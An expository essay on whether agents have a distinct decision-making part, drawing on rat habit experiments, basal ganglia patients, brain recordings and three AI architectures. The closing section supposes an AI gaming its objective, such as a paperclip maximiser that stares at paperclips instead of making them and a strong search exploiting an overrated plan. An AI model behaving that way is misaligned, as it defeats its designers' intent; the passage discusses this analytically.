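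In a 1982 study by Christopher Adams, rats pressed a lever for sugar pellets. Some earned a pellet for each of 100 presses and others for each of 500. Adams then made the pellets unattractive to some rats by pairing them with an injection that caused sickness. Finally, he gave the rats the lever again but delivered no pellets, so that they couldn't learn anything new about what pressing would bring.

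After 100 rewarded presses, rats that had come to dislike the pellets through sickness pressed less than the others. After 500, they pressed about as much as the others, even though they no longer wanted the food. Anthony Dickinson, who worked with Adams, concluded that the longer training had turned an action aimed at food into a habit triggered by the sight of the lever.

The experiment shows that how an animal currently values an outcome need not control what it does. This is evidence that the animal can produce a lever press in two ways, but not that a separate part chooses between them. Henry Yin and colleagues found that the two ways depend on different regions of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. In 2004 they reported that rats with damage to one region kept adjusting to changes in the value of food even after long training. In 2005 they reported that damage to a neighbouring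 region made rats behave habitually after training that would normally leave them sensitive to such changes.

It is less clear that long training has the same effect on people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which they tried to make people's responses habitual through longer training, and all five failed. People do have habits, but they may not show the same neat change between 100 presses and 500.

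Liane Schmidt and colleagues (2008) studied people with the opposite problem, who value a reward but don't work for it. Their 13 patients had damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum. Such patients may do nothing for hours if left alone but act quite normally when told to. Schmidt and colleagues compared the 13 patients with 13 people who had Parkinson's disease and were not taking medication for it.

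Everyone squeezed a handgrip in two tasks. In one, the researchers told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, they could win different amounts of money, and squeezing harder won them more of it. The patients with basal ganglia damage followed the instructions as well as the comparison group. Their sweat response to the sums of money was also similar. But they didn't squeeze harder when more money was at stake, whereas the people with Parkinson's disease did.

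The patients could exert themselves and seemed to register what the money was worth, but its worth didn't affect their effort. This is strong evidence that evaluating an outcome isn't enough to produce action. The evidence that their evaluation was fully intact is weaker, because sweating measures arousal, and a comparison of 13 people with 13 others could miss a moderate difference. The result also doesn't show that the damage destroyed a part that decides, since it may only have cut a connection between evaluation and action.

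A later case fits the idea of a faulty connection. In 2013 Robert Adam and colleagues described a man who had become apathetic after damage to part of the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. Drugs that act on the dopamine system made him more responsive to rewards. That would be surprising if the damage had removed the part of him that decides, but one patient isn't enough to settle the question.

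Researchers have also looked for the place where the brain decides. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories, published recordings from more than 600,000 neurons in 139 mice. The mice turned a wheel to show on which side of a screen a pattern had appeared. The recordings showed activity related to their choices in many areas across the brain.

This counts against a single centre for decisions of this kind, but activity can follow a choice without helping to produce it. In 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues temporarily silenced an area in monkeys' brains whose activity closely tracked their judgements about moving dots, and the judgements hardly changed. Most of the areas in the mouse recordings might likewise have been receiving signals about a decision made in a few of them.

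### Three machine designs

We can know whether a machine has a separate part that decides, because someone built it. In the simplest case, a program combines a fixed utility function with a search procedure. The program predicts what would follow from each possible plan, scores the results with the function and carries out the plan with the highest score. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, worked roughly like this, with a scoring function that its designers had tuned by hand.

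Another design trains a policy, called the actor, together with a learned estimate of value, called the critic. Suppose the critic predicts a total reward of 4 and the actor's move leads to 7. The difference of 3 makes the actor more likely to repeat the move in that situation and raises the critic's prediction. The actor selects the move, and the critic only affects how the actor changes.

Once training is over, an engineer can therefore delete the critic and the machine will behave as before. What remains is a policy with no estimate of value. (Some programs combine the designs. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, uses a learned policy to suggest moves and a learned estimate of value to judge positions, with a search that draws on both.)

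We can give all three designs a version of Adams's test. Suppose each machine has learned to press a lever for pellets, and we then change the value of a pellet from 1 to −1 without further training.

| Design | What selects the action | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Utility function with search | The search, using the function | Stops pressing |
| Policy with a value estimate | The policy | Goes on pressing until it has learned from new rewards |
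| Policy alone | The policy | Goes on pressing |

The machine with a search behaves like the rats with 100 rewarded presses, and the other two machines behave like the rats with 500. The test can't distinguish the second design from the third, because the critic has no influence on the next action. It also doesn't prove that the rats with 100 presses have a utility function and a search, since other mechanisms might adjust as quickly.

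The search is a clear example of a separate part that decides. It works with any utility function we give it, and the function alone doesn't choose an action. But a policy can act without a utility function, so choice doesn't require this separation.

### Why evaluation and planning mix

No agent in a complicated world could store the best action for every possible state (a complete policy) or generate all possible plans and compare them (a pure search). Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, imagines describing the world by just 300 features, each either present or absent. That gives 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of elementary particles in the universe.

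In Pollock's solution, the agent uses values twice. It first uses them to select goals, which are limited changes it would like to make, and looks only for plans that would achieve one of them. It then uses values again to evaluate each plan, including its side effects. A man who wants vanilla ice cream may make getting some a goal. But if a friend will give it to him only after he has eaten a dill pickle, he should reject the plan, because the ice cream is worth less after a pickle than by itself.

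An agent can't evaluate a plan in isolation, because the agent's other plans affect what it will require and achieve. Pollock concludes that an agent has to evaluate all its plans together and adopt a new plan only if this improves the whole set. This supports Bratman's view that existing plans shape later choices, and gives a reason for it that doesn't depend on habit.

Storing the values raises a similar problem. Pollock argues that a person can't store a ranking of everything she cares about. If 150 features matter to her, the ranking would need at least 2³⁰⁰ entries, but one estimate puts human memory at around a billion bits. She would need only roughly 300 numbers if she used Loui's shortcut of adding up the values of separate features and noting the exceptions.

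On this account, the agent works out the value of an outcome when it needs it, so the utility function isn't a finished table that some other part consults. The agent's goals determine which outcomes it considers. Evaluation and planning are different jobs, but both contribute to the decision, and neither produces a complete result for a third part to act on.

Pollock also finds a gap between what people want and what they like. He knows he always enjoys skiing when he goes, but this doesn't make him want to go. Someone may also crave a dish that she knows she won't enjoy. He regards both as failures of rationality. They resemble the patients' failure to work for money in one respect, because an evaluation is present and doesn't have its usual effect on motivation. But people without brain damage can fail in this way too, so we should be careful about treating every such failure as the loss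 of a component.

AI researchers disagree about whether advanced machines will keep their goals separate from their planning. Some argue that nobody can write a suitable utility function in advance. Suppose designers want a machine to maximise the number of paperclips. If the function scores what the machine's cameras see, the machine will score highest by staring at paperclips instead of making them. If it scores the machine's internal model of the world, the function may stop making sense when the machine learns to represent the world differently. They conclude that the machine will have to learn its utility function, so its experiences could change its goals.

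Others reply that a designer can add a search that uses a learned function to rate plans. This seems right, but the two parts would affect each other in a way that they don't in chess. Suppose the learned function wildly overrates one plan in a thousand. A machine that considers 10 plans has about a 1 per cent chance of finding such a plan, while one that considers 10,000 is almost certain to find one and will then choose it. A function that works well with a weak search may therefore fail with a strong one. Some expect the machine's behaviour to become incoherent when this happens. Their critics answer that it could just as well pursue a strange goal consistently.

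We can judge how separate two parts are by replacing one and seeing whether the other still works. In a satellite navigation system, the goal is separate from the planner, because the same program will plan a route to any destination the driver enters. A trained policy has no separate goal to replace, so changing its goal usually means training it again. A machine that combines a learned utility function with a search falls between these two. The search will still run with a different function, but the quality of its plans depends on how accurately the new function scores the unusual plans that a thorough search will find.
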